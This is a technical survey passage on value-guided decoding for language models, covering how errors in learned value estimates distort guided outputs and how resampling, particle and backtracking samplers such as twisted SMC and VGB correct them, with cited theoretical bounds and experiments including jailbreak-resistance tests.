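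Yang and Klein reported a case in which probes failed. They compared their method with PPLM, which trains shallow predictors on GPT-2's top layer and uses them to adjust the model's activations. PPLM's predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor, and it completed none of the couplets correctly. Yang and Klein suspect that the top layer doesn't hold information about metre and rhyme in an accessible form. Their own predictors read the text instead. Metre and rhyme depend on sound, so this 2021 result is weak evidence about probes for harmful content in newer models.

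### The prefixes that guidance selects

Each of these losses averages over training prefixes. If the base model generated those prefixes, the value model is trained mostly on text that the base model usually writes, but guidance steers generation toward other text. Under exact guidance, a prefix appears h(s)/h(s₀) times as often as in the base model's responses.

For example, suppose one in 1,000 responses to a hostile prompt is acceptable, but half of the responses that begin with a certain opening are. Guidance makes this opening 500 times as common. If the base model writes it once in 10,000 responses, a training set of 10,000 responses contains it about once, but 5% of guided responses begin with it.

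Errors make the mismatch worse, because guidance favours prefixes that the value model overrates. Suppose another opening appears once in 100,000 base responses and has a desirability of 0.0005, but the model estimates it at 0.5. Guidance then produces this opening about 1,000 times as often as it should. The error hardly affects the training loss, which is one reason a low loss doesn't guarantee good samples.

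Collecting more base-model responses is a slow remedy, because seeing the first opening 100 times would take a million responses. Starting responses with the guided model, as Zhou and colleagues and Bobbili and colleagues do, supplies such prefixes much faster. Zhou and colleagues keep the data from all earlier rounds and saw no major improvement after the second round. Their theoretical guarantee also requires inserting a random token where the base model takes over, so that the value model is also trained on choices that guidance would have avoided.

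### Retraining on guided samples

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the iterative method described earlier, in which the guided model writes whole responses from the second round on. They sampled four responses per prompt and trained a 1-billion-parameter value model to predict the plain reward, using squared error.

The tests used Llama models with 3 billion parameters for summaries and 8 billion for dialogue. The baselines were ARGS, FUDGE-style regression, and VAS, which mixes final rewards with the value model's own later estimates. The average rewards in the table come from a search that kept several partial responses, extended each with several blocks of text, and retained the blocks with the highest values. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a method's dialogue responses to the base model's.

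| Method | Summaries: average reward | Dialogue: average reward | Dialogue: preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 | not reported |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 | 64.9% |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 | 68.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 | not reported |
| Liu and colleagues, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 | 77.5% |

The second round added little for summaries but more for dialogue. A third round on dialogue raised the reward only to 3.15. The table doesn't isolate the effect of better-matched prefixes, because the second round also adds training data and replaces rewards under the base model with rewards under guidance. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method used eight times as much training computation as FUDGE or VAS, but half as much as DPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's outputs to the base model's 72.5% of the time. The ranking of the baselines is also unsettled,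 since on summarization, Rashid and colleagues found that ARGS scored well above controlled decoding, which trains its values the same way as the FUDGE baseline here.

Another result fits the explanation that guidance makes the value model score text unlike its training data. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the guidance on summaries, the rewards of all three baselines began to fall once the KL divergence passed 0.4. At a divergence of 0.8, their method reached about 3.5, while the baselines stayed below 3.2. A flawed reward model can't explain the fall, because the measured reward is the same one the guidance is meant to increase.

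The value model also worked with base models that had not generated its training data. It was trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, and it raised average reward by 11.8 for that model, 11.5 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 12.8 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues then trained two value models for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The first learned from the responses of a safety-trained Llama 3 and the second from those of an uncensored version. The uncensored Llama 3 responded safely to 65.3% of the 200 test prompts without guidance, 81.0% with the first value model, and 86.2% with the second. The safety-trained Llama 3 responded safely to 92.9% without guidance, 96.1% with the first value model, and 97.5% with the second. The difference between those last two results is about three prompts. Liu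 and colleagues suspect that the uncensored model's responses were more varied and so taught the value model more.

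## How small errors in the value distort whole responses

A trained value model is slightly wrong at almost every prefix, and token guidance uses its estimates hundreds of times in one response. The pattern of these errors, as well as their size, affects how far the finished responses end up from the target.

### The exact distortion

Write the estimate as ĥ(s) = e(s) · h(s), where e is the error factor. Token guidance gives each next token a weight of π_ref(a | s) · h(sa) · e(sa). Without the last factor, the weights would produce the target's own token probabilities, so

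q̂(a | s) = π*(a | s) · e(sa) / ē(s),  with ē(s) = Σ_b π*(b | s) · e(sb)

Here ē(s) is the average error factor over the possible next tokens, weighted by how often the target uses them. Multiplying over a response of T tokens gives

q̂(y) / π*(y) = [e(s₁)/ē(s₀)] · [e(s₂)/ē(s₁)] · … · [e(s_T)/ē(s_{T−1})]

This assumes that the estimate at a given prefix is always the same, as it is with a trained value model.

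In the earlier two-token example, suppose the value model assigns A a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5 and values B correctly. A's error factor is 1.5, and the average factor is 0.678 × 1.5 + 0.322 × 1 = 1.339. A's probability therefore rises by a factor of 1.5/1.339, from 67.8% to 75.9%. The increase is much smaller than 50% because A already accounts for most of the average. The probability of a token that is rare under the target rises by nearly its full error factor, as it did for the overrated opening earlier.

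An error factor shared by all siblings cancels, because it equals their average.

The error factor is e = exp((V̂ − V)/β), so a given mistake in the soft value produces a larger error factor when β is small. Einbinder and colleagues cite this amplification in arguing that a threshold-based rule can be more robust.

### One overrated letter

Rohatgi and colleagues give a simple example in which a small error recurs throughout a response. The base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each with probability one third, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The target therefore consists of random strings of *a* and *b*. The value estimates are too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is *a*, and exact otherwise. At every step, guidance picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of one half. With ε = 0.1, the probability is 52.4%.

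| Length | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guidance | Total variation distance | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 | 11 |

The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length T, but the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of T. At 10,000 letters, the surplus is 238 and the standard deviation is 50, so anyone who counted the a's could nearly always tell a guided string from a target string. The total variation distance grows roughly as ε√T until it approaches its maximum of 1. The KL divergence grows in proportion to T, and so does the shortfall on the regularised objective, which is β times this divergence.

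None of these strings contains a c, because the true value after a c is zero and so is the estimate. A distance of 0.98 can therefore occur without any unacceptable output. However, the guided strings cover the target poorly. Half of the target's 10,000-letter strings have no more a's than b's, and guidance makes each of these at least 85,000 times too rare. Recovering them by drawing more guided strings and selecting among them would be very slow. Rejection sampling would not have this bias, but even for 100 letters it would need about 4 × 10^17 draws per acceptable string.

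Now suppose the errors have random directions. A coin flip at each prefix decides which of the two acceptable letters gets the 10% overestimate, and the choice then stays fixed. Renaming the letters at each prefix turns this case into the previous one, so the total variation distance is the same and the errors distort single strings just as badly. But the overall frequency of a stays close to 50%, because errors at different prefixes push in different directions. At the first letter, the frequency is off by 2.4 percentage points. By the eleventh, the errors at 1,024 prefixes average out, and the typical deviation is below 0.1 points.

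For safety, this difference matters more than the total variation distance. When a value model's errors are unrelated to each other, they change which acceptable responses appear but have little effect on the share of responses with a broad property that takes many tokens to build up. If the model always slightly overrates the same feature, such as a confident tone, it shifts every response toward that feature.

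The square-root growth is also the worst that small, bounded error factors can cause. Suppose that every error factor lies between 1/κ and κ. Reweighting the next-token probabilities by such factors produces a KL divergence of at most (log κ)²/2 per token. Adding these up and applying Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, gives

total variation distance ≤ ½ · log κ · √T

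With errors of up to 10% in either direction, the distance over 100 tokens is at most 0.48. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general bound, T · √(2 log κ), which is much looser and exceeds 1 at three tokens. Even with the tighter bound, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 over 500 tokens requires every estimate to be within about 0.9% of the true value, up to a common factor.

### A value that arrives one token late

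The second example from Rohatgi and colleagues has a larger error with a different pattern. The base model writes T random binary digits. The reward is the fraction of 1s, and β is 1/T, so each additional 1 multiplies a string's weight by e (about 2.718). In the target distribution, each digit is a 1 with probability 73.1%.

Now suppose that the value model outputs the correct value of the previous prefix instead of the current one. Its estimates are always within a factor of two of the true value, at 1.86 times that value after a zero and 0.68 times after a one. But both possible next digits follow the same prefix, so they get the same score. Guidance therefore reproduces the base model, which generates ones half of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1, this scores 0.12 below the optimum on the regularised objective, regardless of length.

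The delayed value comes too late to help choose between sibling tokens. It does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, but token guidance can't act on this because, unlike some samplers, it can't delete tokens and try again.

### Mismatches between neighbouring prefixes

The Bellman error, written as the average estimate over the next tokens divided by the current estimate, equals ē(s)/e(s). Regrouping the terms of the distortion formula brings these ratios out:

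q̂(y) / π*(y) = [e(y)/e(s₀)] · [e(s₀)/ē(s₀)] · [e(s₁)/ē(s₁)] · … · [e(s_{T−1})/ē(s_{T−1})]

A response's distortion therefore comes from the error at its end, relative to the error at the prompt, and from the Bellman errors along the way. If the program uses the true reward for complete responses, e(y) = 1 and the Bellman errors account for all the differences in distortion between responses.

Zhu and Lu prove a bound on this effect. They assume that the estimate at every prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average estimate over its next tokens. After t tokens, the distribution of guided prefixes is then within a total variation distance of 2tε of the intended one, which weights each prefix by its base probability times its estimate. For complete responses, the intended distribution is the target if the estimates equal the true rewards. Applying the same next-token rule to two distributions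 cannot move them further apart, so each token adds only the effect of its own mismatch, which is at most 2ε.

Since total variation never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2T), or 0.1% for a 500-token response. An upper bound can't show that token guidance stops giving a meaningful improvement beyond this point, although Zhu and Lu treat it as doing so. In the example with the overrated letter, the Bellman error is about 5%, so the bound reaches 1 after ten letters, while the actual distance is about 0.06.

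The error does grow linearly in some cases, though. Suppose the base model starts with A or B equally often and the value model rates them equally. After A, every estimate is 1% below the average of the estimates one token later, and after B it is 1% above. Over 100 tokens, these mismatches compound, so A's true desirability is 2.7 times its estimate and B's is its estimate divided by 2.7. The target starts with A 88% of the time, but guidance does so only 50% of the time, a distance of 0.38. For short responses, the distance in this example is about tε/2, a quarter of the bound.

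This case does not contradict the square-root bound, because the error factors at A and B are large. We can infer little from a 1% Bellman error about the error factor early in a long response. Conversely, if every error factor is within 10% of 1, no Bellman error can exceed 21%. But errors of that size at every token would make the bound of 2tε useless after three tokens.

*DIMOS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of one guided step in models that design DNA, RNA and proteins, and separates the part due to value estimation from two other sources. A bound on one step leaves open how much the whole response is affected. Step errors add up at most linearly, so an error of 0.2% per step is enough, in principle, to allow the maximum distance after 500 steps.

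Better sampling cannot always make up for a large Bellman error. Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, any sampler that uses only base-model samples and value estimates needs time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for a response of T tokens. In their construction for ε = 1, there are two possible tokens at each step, and responses that begin with one secret opening, two thirds of the full length, make up more than half of the target. The estimates are the same for every opening of that length, so the sampler has to find the secret one by trial and error. The estimates double with each further token after the secret opening and halve after any other. For 500 tokens, (1 + ε)^(2T/3) is about 28 with ε = 0.01 and about 6 × 10^13 with ε = 0.1.

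### Values that are exact for another reward

Some estimates are wrong but have no Bellman error at all. Rohatgi and colleagues call them *consistent*. Each estimate equals the average over its next tokens, so all the ratios e(s)/ē(s) in the regrouped formula are 1 and only the first factor remains:

q̂(y) / π*(y) = e(y) / e(s₀)

A consistent estimate is the exact value function for a different reward, the one implied by its scores for complete responses. Guidance with this estimate samples exactly from the target for that reward, so the only remaining error is the difference between the two targets, regardless of the number of steps. Rohatgi and colleagues bound this distance by √(2 log κ) for responses of any length, which gives 0.44 for errors of up to 10%. Calculating the worst case directly from the formula gives 0.048.

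In the three-letter example, suppose the scores of complete strings are 10% too high when the last letter is a, and all earlier estimates are exact averages of these scores. Guidance then overuses a only in the last position, and the total variation distance is 0.024 whether the string has 100 letters or 10,000.

Value models trained by regression are not guaranteed to be consistent, because the network produces each estimate separately. By contrast, the log-ratio of a fine-tuned model to its reference model, called an *implicit value*, is always consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains an earlier finding that implicit values seem to work better than explicit ones for choosing individual tokens. They add that implicit values may be harder to learn.

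The guarantee is limited because it takes the final error factor as given. Guiding the base model with an implicit value reproduces the fine-tuned model, including its mistakes. If that model's probabilities are 1% too high for each token of a certain response, these errors still multiply over the response's length, but in the fine-tuned model rather than through guidance.

Consistency also depends on which base model is used for the averaging. W2S-AlignTree guides a larger model with log-ratios from a pair of small models. These log-ratios are generally not consistent for the larger model, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

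### Why a low average error is not enough

Statistical theory for regression usually guarantees a small average error over the data distribution, not a small error factor at every prefix. For each of three natural measures of average or absolute error, Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which the value estimates have very low error by that measure but contain almost no useful information. The strings below have 40 binary digits.

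Value estimates can have a tiny average error under the base model and still cause a sampler to miss half of the target distribution. In one example, the base model writes random binary digits, and only strings that begin with 20 zeros have any weight. Among these, one secret ending has a weight of about 1 and each of the other million or so endings has a weight of about one millionth, so the secret string makes up half of the target. The estimates are exact for the first 20 digits, but after that they treat all endings alike. Averaged over the base model's prefixes, the ratio of true to estimated value differs from 1 by at most one part in a million, because the errors occur only after 20 zeros, and the base model rarely writes that opening. But every string in the target begins this way, and the estimates don't depend on the secret ending. For any given sampler that uses them, there is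 therefore some secret ending that it produces at most about once in a million attempts.

Estimates of the desirability can have a small absolute error and still leave sampling slow. Suppose only one string is acceptable, and the estimates are zero for the first 20 digits and exact afterwards. The true values of the early prefixes are at most one in a million, so the absolute error never exceeds that. A sampler still has to guess the first 20 digits, which takes on the order of a million attempts. Absolute error also depends on an arbitrary scale, because halving all the weights and estimates halves the error without changing the task.

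Rohatgi and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a constant to every estimate. If the absolute error is never more than ε times the prompt's desirability, adding that maximum error to every estimate keeps the averages of e and 1/e over the target's prefixes at or below 1 + 2ε, and their backtracking algorithm has a guarantee under this condition. The remedy requires knowing roughly how desirable the prompt is, and less desirable prompts need smaller absolute errors. If only one response in 1,000 is acceptable, the errors have to be about 1,000 times smaller than on a prompt where almost every response is acceptable.

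Estimates of the soft value can have a small mean squared error under both the base model and the target and still make a sampler miss much of the target's probability. In one construction, the base model almost always starts with a one, while the target starts with a zero half of the time and then nearly always follows a secret string. After a zero, the estimates depend only on the length of the prefix and equal the true values along the secret string. The error is small under the base model because a zero rarely comes first, and small under the target because its prefixes almost always follow the secret string, where the estimates are correct. But the sampler can't find the secret string, because prefixes that leave it get the same estimates as prefixes of the same length that follow it. At least a quarter of the target's probability lies on a string that the sampler makes more than 100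 billion times too rare. Using a higher fixed power of the error instead of its square doesn't help.

The sufficient condition rules this case out because it averages e itself, so an enormous overestimate counts in full even at a very rare prefix, whereas squaring its logarithm would shrink it. Developers can partly check the condition with ordinary samples from the base model. If no prefix has a desirability of zero, the target's average of e at a given length equals the average estimate over the base model's prefixes, divided by the prompt's desirability. A moderately sized sample would still miss rare prefixes whose desirability the value model greatly overestimates.

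These results concern what a low training error guarantees, not how trained networks usually behave. The secret strings work like passwords, and a network trained on ordinary text probably makes less contrived errors. The first and third constructions also assume that the sampler has no access to the true reward of a finished response, although many practical systems do. A sampler with that access could eventually recognise the secret string, but it would still have to find it.

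### Experiments with trained values

Rohatgi and colleagues tested whether the two patterns from their examples also arise when a network learns the values from rollouts. They used synthetic tasks small enough that they could measure the errors directly.

The ABC task used strings of 5 to 10 letters, with the same letters as the three-letter example. For each prefix length, the researchers trained a separate small network on the outcomes of 500, 1,000 or 10,000 rollouts. They used the true rewards for complete strings, so every output was acceptable and only the distribution could be wrong. They drew ten times as many samples as there were acceptable strings, measured the KL divergence from the target, and repeated the procedure ten times. Token guidance ended further from the target than a sampler that can backtrack, and the gap widened as the strings got longer.

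This agrees with the theory that errors accumulate, but the strings tested were very short. With ten samples per possible string, even a perfect sampler would show a measured divergence of about 0.05. A consistent 10% overestimate of one letter would add only about 0.01 at ten letters, so the effect of such small errors would be hard to see at these lengths.

The parity task recreates the delayed value. The base model writes 8 to 10 groups of four or five binary digits. It chooses each digit in a group at random except the last, which is 0 if the earlier digits in the group contain an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. A string is acceptable if every group ends in 0. The second-to-last digit of each group therefore decides whether the group succeeds, but the result appears only in the next digit.

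A network can score the last digit just by reading it, but scoring the second-to-last digit correctly requires learning to determine whether a sum of several digits is even, which is notoriously difficult for the usual training methods. If the network has learned to score only the last digit, token guidance has a 50% chance of ruining each group, so an attempt at ten groups succeeds about once in 1,024 tries.

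The researchers saved the networks at regular intervals during training and drew 100 samples from each sampler at each stage, with a limit of one minute per sample. After the earliest stages, token guidance took more time and more steps than the backtracking sampler to find an acceptable string, and it ran out of time more often. Its disadvantage grew with the number and size of the groups.

They also measured how often token guidance made a mistake at each position in eight groups of five digits, starting from prefixes drawn from the target distribution. The networks learned the last digit of each group much sooner than the second-to-last. Backtracking had its advantage between these two points, when the value model could detect a mistake but not yet prevent it.

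## Correcting the errors by resampling and backtracking

Token guidance never revisits a choice, so it can't use a later, better estimate to undo an earlier mistake. Two kinds of samplers can undo such mistakes. Particle methods extend many partial responses in parallel and drop the ones that turn out badly. Backtracking methods extend a single response but sometimes delete its last token. Both use the reward of the finished response to cancel errors in the estimates made for partial responses.

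### Propose, weight, resample

Zhao and colleagues call their particle method twisted sequential Monte Carlo. The program keeps N particles and repeats three operations for each token:

1. It draws a next token a for every particle from a proposal distribution p(a | s), which can be the base model or token guidance.
2. It gives every particle the weight [π_ref(a | s)/p(a | s)] · [ĥ(sa)/ĥ(s)]. The first ratio corrects for drawing tokens from something other than the base model, and the second is the change in estimated desirability.
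3. It draws N new particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

At the last token, the true exp(r(y)/β) replaces ĥ(sa). The program then samples one finished response with probability proportional to its final weight.

Resampling adds randomness, so many programs resample only when the weights become uneven. Until then, they multiply each particle's successive weights together. They often measure unevenness by the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of about 1.9.

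In the two-token example, suppose again that the value model rates A at 0.75 instead of 0.5, and that one more token decides whether the response is acceptable. Token guidance starts with A 75.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% under the target. If guidance chooses each particle's tokens, a particle that began with A ends with weight 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and one that began with B ends with weight 1. The final draw is therefore weighted towards particles that began with B, and using more particles brings the result closer to the target.

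| Particles | Share of responses that start with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 72.3% |
| 4 | 70.1% |
| 16 | 68.4% |
| Target | 67.8% |

### An unbiased estimate from a biased sampler

The same run also estimates the normalising constant Z. The program sets the prompt's estimate to 1, averages the weights at each step, and multiplies the averages. Zhao and colleagues show that the expected value of this product, Ẑ, is exactly Z for any number of particles and any intermediate estimates. However, the estimates must not be zero at a prefix that the target uses, because no particle would survive there.

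With a single guided particle in the example, Ẑ is 0.527 when the particle starts with A and 0.79 when it starts with B. The average, weighted by how often each start occurs, is 0.59, the true Z. The sampler still starts with A too often because it outputs one response per run and weights all runs equally, even though runs that start with A have a lower Ẑ.

Golowich and colleagues prove that weighting each run by its Ẑ would give every response exactly its target probability. They also show that the sampler's total variation distance from the target is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z. For the single particle, this bound is 8.15 percentage points, which is exactly the sampler's error.

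Zhao and colleagues use Ẑ to test samplers. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z, and a related calculation that starts from an exact target sample gives an upper bound on log Z. The gap between the two bounds limits how far the sampler can be from the target. Without an exact sample, Ẑ can be misleading. If only one run in 1,000 finds a region that holds half of the target's probability, the other 999 will each give about Z/2.

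### Accepting or rejecting whole runs

Golowich and colleagues turn the result about Ẑ into an algorithm. After each particle run, the algorithm keeps the output with probability proportional to Ẑ, capped at 1, and otherwise starts again. In the example, it keeps runs that start with A two thirds as often as runs that start with B, which gives the correct 67.8% even with one particle per run. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the remaining error falls exponentially as the number of particles grows. For a fixed accuracy, the required number of particles is roughly proportional to the response length, and the number of restarts doesn't depend on it.

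Zhu and Lu use *Metropolis–Hastings*, a standard method that compares a current sample with a proposed replacement. The program writes a response by token guidance and records its Ẑ. It then writes another response and switches to it with probability

min(1, Ẑ of the new response / Ẑ of the current response)

In the example, a response that starts with A replaces one that starts with B two thirds of the time, while a response that starts with B always replaces one that starts with A. After many comparisons, the current response starts with A 67.8% of the time.

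The speed of convergence depends on the Bellman error. If each estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average estimate over its next tokens, every comparison multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1 − (1 + ε)^(−2T), where T is the number of tokens. For 500 tokens, this bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in distance after 32 comparisons if ε = 0.2%, but only after about 97,000 if ε = 1%.

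When each step is a whole sentence, the program can't sum over all possible next steps, so it averages the estimates over a sample of candidates. Zhu and Lu store this average with the response and reuse it in later comparisons. The acceptance rule is then exact for the enlarged process that includes the sampled candidates, so sampling noise slows the method down but doesn't change the distribution it converges to. They also analyse a version that re-estimates the averages for every comparison, which lets the estimation errors accumulate. The total computation for the version that stores the averages grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps when ε is at most of order 1/T.

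### How many particles are enough

Plain sequential Monte Carlo, with tokens from the base model and no final acceptance step, has a simpler guarantee. Golowich and colleagues prove that

total variation distance ≤ T · √( C · (1 + χ²) / N )

C is the *action-level coverage*, the largest value of the ratio h(sa)/h(s). This is the largest factor by which a token's probability under the target can exceed its probability under the base model. C can be large on a hostile prompt. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's responses is acceptable, but half of those that begin with "Sorry" are. Then C is at least 5,000, and the base model begins with "Sorry" at most once in 5,000 responses, so a small population will probably contain no particle that begins this way. Using token guidance as the proposal helps because the program scores "Sorry" even if the base model would hardly ever sample it.

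The other quantity, χ², is the largest *chi-squared divergence*, over all prefix lengths, between the target's prefixes and those that the estimates favour. At a given length it equals

(average of e) · (average of 1/e) − 1

where e is the error factor and both averages run over the target's prefixes. It is zero if all estimates at that length are wrong by the same factor. Overrating A by 50% in the example gives 0.036. Errors of up to a factor of two in either direction give at most 0.56, so they raise the number of particles in the bound by at most 56%.

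A few severely underrated prefixes can make the average of 1/e enormous. For this case, Golowich and colleagues prove another version of the bound, which instead adds the target probability of such prefixes to the error. This bound can stay small despite very large mistakes at rare prefixes, but the sampler may miss those prefixes. Missing them is acceptable for safety if they lead to a few unusual safe answers, but not if they lead to the only safe answers to a particular kind of prompt.

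The bound is far too pessimistic to use for choosing N. With exact values, 500 tokens and C = 2, it requires 50 million particles for a distance of 0.1. Zhu and Lu's bound requires only 160,000 particles in a comparable case, but it also depends on the largest factor by which an estimate can fall from one token to the next. A token that ruins an otherwise safe response makes this factor very large, or infinite if the estimate drops to zero.

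Some of the cost comes from the resampling step. Dividing by the total weight makes each particle's chance of survival depend on which other particles happen to be present. This is why plain sequential Monte Carlo is inexact even with perfect values. Golowich and colleagues remove this dependence in a variant called SMC-RS. To fill the population at the next length, the program repeatedly picks a random current particle, draws one more token from the base model, and accepts the result with probability

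ĥ(sa) / (η · ĥ(s))

where the constant η is large enough to keep this below 1. It continues until it has accepted N particles. With one particle, this is ordinary token guidance, so it is exact when the values are exact.

The distance for SMC-RS is at most the sum of √χ² over all lengths, divided by √N, where N is the number of particles. If every estimate is within 1% of the truth, this bound requires about 2,500 particles to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 500 tokens. The square-root bound for token guidance already guarantees a distance of at most 0.11 with a single response, so the SMC-RS bound is also loose.

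Golowich and colleagues also prove that a fixed number of particles is not enough for any *myopic* method, meaning one that decides what to keep at one length without consulting estimates for longer prefixes. Even if C is 2 and every estimate is within a factor of about 20 of the truth, log T/(4 log log T) particles are too few for sufficiently long responses. In the worst case, a method with that many particles almost never produces a set of responses that makes up at least half of the target. This threshold grows so slowly that it is still below two particles for a million tokens. The theorem therefore shows that the number of particles myopic methods need must depend on length, but gives little indication of how many a real system needs. The gap between this lower bound and the upper bounds, which grow at least in proportion to the length, remains open.

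### A walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues correct errors with a single response that can shrink as well as grow. Their algorithm, VGB, generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. The walk moves on a tree in which the root is the prompt, each branch adds a token, and the leaves are complete responses. At a prefix s, the possible moves have these weights:

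- append token a: π_ref(a | s) · ĥ(sa)
- delete the last token: ĥ(s)

The program rescales the weights so that they add up to one, then draws a move. It can't delete anything from the prompt or append anything to a complete response. In the version Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, it also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that the walk converges to a stable distribution.

The weights for appending a token are the same as in token guidance. They sum to the average estimate over the next tokens, so the Bellman error determines how often the walk deletes a token. With exact values, the sum equals h(s), and half of the walk's moves are deletions. If the average is lower than the current estimate, deletion becomes more likely.

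This allows VGB to use information that becomes available too late for token guidance. In the earlier example, where the value was delayed by one digit, token guidance could not favour ones over zeros. VGB can't favour ones when it appends a digit either, but its next move deletes that digit 65% of the time if it is a zero and 41% of the time if it is a one.

### Why the complete responses come out right

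We assign the branch between s and sa a strength of π_ref(sa) · ĥ(sa), where π_ref(sa) is the base model's probability of writing the whole prefix sa. Multiplying the move weights at s by π_ref(s) gives the strengths of the branches that meet at s, so VGB picks among those branches in proportion to their strength. In the long run, such a walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total strength of its branches.

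A complete response has only one branch. If the program uses the true final reward, the strength of that branch is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is proportional to the target probability. The intermediate estimates don't appear in this expression, so they affect how quickly the walk settles and how long it spends on unfinished text, but not the relative frequencies of complete responses. This holds as long as no estimate is zero for a partial response that can lead to a complete one with positive target probability.

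Backtracking makes the computation much longer. With exact values, the walk moves forward and backward equally often, so it needs on the order of T² moves to get from the prompt to a complete response. For 500 tokens, that is about 250,000 moves, compared with 500 for token guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that on the order of T²(1 + ε)^4 steps are enough if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Errors of up to a factor of two therefore multiply this bound by 16, but the bound doesn't become exponential in the length.

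A run that stops after a fixed number of steps usually ends on unfinished text. With exact values, the walk is at a complete response only 1/(2T) of the time, where T is the response length in tokens, so about one run in 1,000 succeeds when T is 500. Repeating failed runs raises the total computation to order T³. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses brings it back to order T².

Rohatgi and colleagues give a weaker guarantee when only the averages of e and 1/e are bounded. Except for responses that make up a small share δ of the target's probability, VGB produces each response at most 48T(1 + ε)²/δ times less often than the target does. For 500 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 960,000. Golowich and colleagues guarantee a small total variation distance under the same bounds on the averages, provided that action-level coverage is bounded and the final reward is exact. Their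 particle method also needs only T rounds of parallel computation, while VGB must make its moves one after another.

### The exponential lower bound and VGB's guarantee

VGB's polynomial running time is consistent with Zhu and Lu's lower bound, under which any sampler can need time of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3), because the two results measure error differently. In the lower bound, ε limits the mismatch between an estimate and the average estimate one token later, while in VGB's guarantee it limits the mismatch between an estimate and the true value.

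A constant one-step error can grow into an error relative to the true value that is exponential in the output's length. In Zhu and Lu's construction, all openings have the same estimated value, but the secret opening's true desirability is (1 + ε)^(T/3) times its estimate. For ε = 10% and T = 500 tokens, this is a factor of about 8 million. VGB assumes a constant error factor, which excludes such a value function. Substituting 8 million into VGB's formula for the compute required gives a bound too large to be useful.

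Estimates within a factor of two of the true values can have one-step mismatches of up to a factor of four. Zhu and Lu proved that some value functions with mismatches that large are exponentially hard to use. Those that stay close to the true values are not among them.

A low Bellman error is therefore weak evidence that backtracking or resampling will take a practical amount of compute, unless the error is small compared with 1/T. Checking the value estimates against complete rollouts is more informative, at least for the prefixes that rollouts commonly reach.

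### Tests of backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on two language-model tasks from Botta and colleagues, who had used a simpler form of backtracking. When a verifier rejected a prefix, the simpler method erased a fixed number of tokens and replaced them with the base model's most probable ones. It could do this up to a set number of times. Botta and colleagues wanted one valid output and did not try to match the target distribution.

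The first task uses the Dyck grammar, which generates strings of correctly nested brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small model on 32-character strings in which 80% of the brackets were square and 20% were round. The model completed typical strings almost perfectly but made many more mistakes after prefixes with mostly round brackets. They chose a prefix of 16 round brackets and trained a value model on 10,000 completions.

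One test compared VGB with methods that choose among blocks of tokens, with five block lengths and up to 32 candidates per block. It measured the accuracy of the completions and the number of different correct ones. No setting of the other methods beat VGB on both. In a second test with 12 unusual openings, VGB also came closer to the target distribution than token guidance, except early in the value model's training. VGB needed fewer model queries than rejection sampling of whole responses.

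In the second task, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Rohatgi and colleagues collected 1,000 valid test cases from each sampler and repeated this with 20 random seeds. VGB showed an advantage on one of the three measures. It matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2 for token guidance, a difference of about twice its standard error. The two samplers did about equally well on the types of objects in the test cases, and 37% of the outputs were distinct for both.

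VGB can also work without a trained value model. In another test, the same Qwen model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". The value estimate was zero if an "e" had appeared and otherwise α raised to the number of remaining tokens. This estimate would be exact if each remaining token independently avoided "e" with probability α. Changing α has no effect on token guidance, because every candidate for the next token leaves the same number of tokens to write, so token guidance only masks out candidates that contain "e". In VGB, α affects how often the algorithm backtracks. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from token guidance, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

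The implementation in these experiments stopped at the first complete response instead of letting the walk settle. This saves a lot of time but loses the guarantee that errors in the estimates cancel. In the example where the value model overrates A, stopping this way would produce A 71.6% of the time, which removes only about half of token guidance's error. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and leave its size as an open question.

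### Tests of particles

Testing a particle method against its target is difficult because the exact values are usually unknown. Golowich and colleagues avoid this problem with a *prompt-switching* task, in which the base model is a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one prompt and the target is the same model with another. The reward weight of a response is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt, and the same ratio for a prefix gives that prefix's exact desirability. The researchers can also sample directly from the target and compare those samples with the particle method's output.

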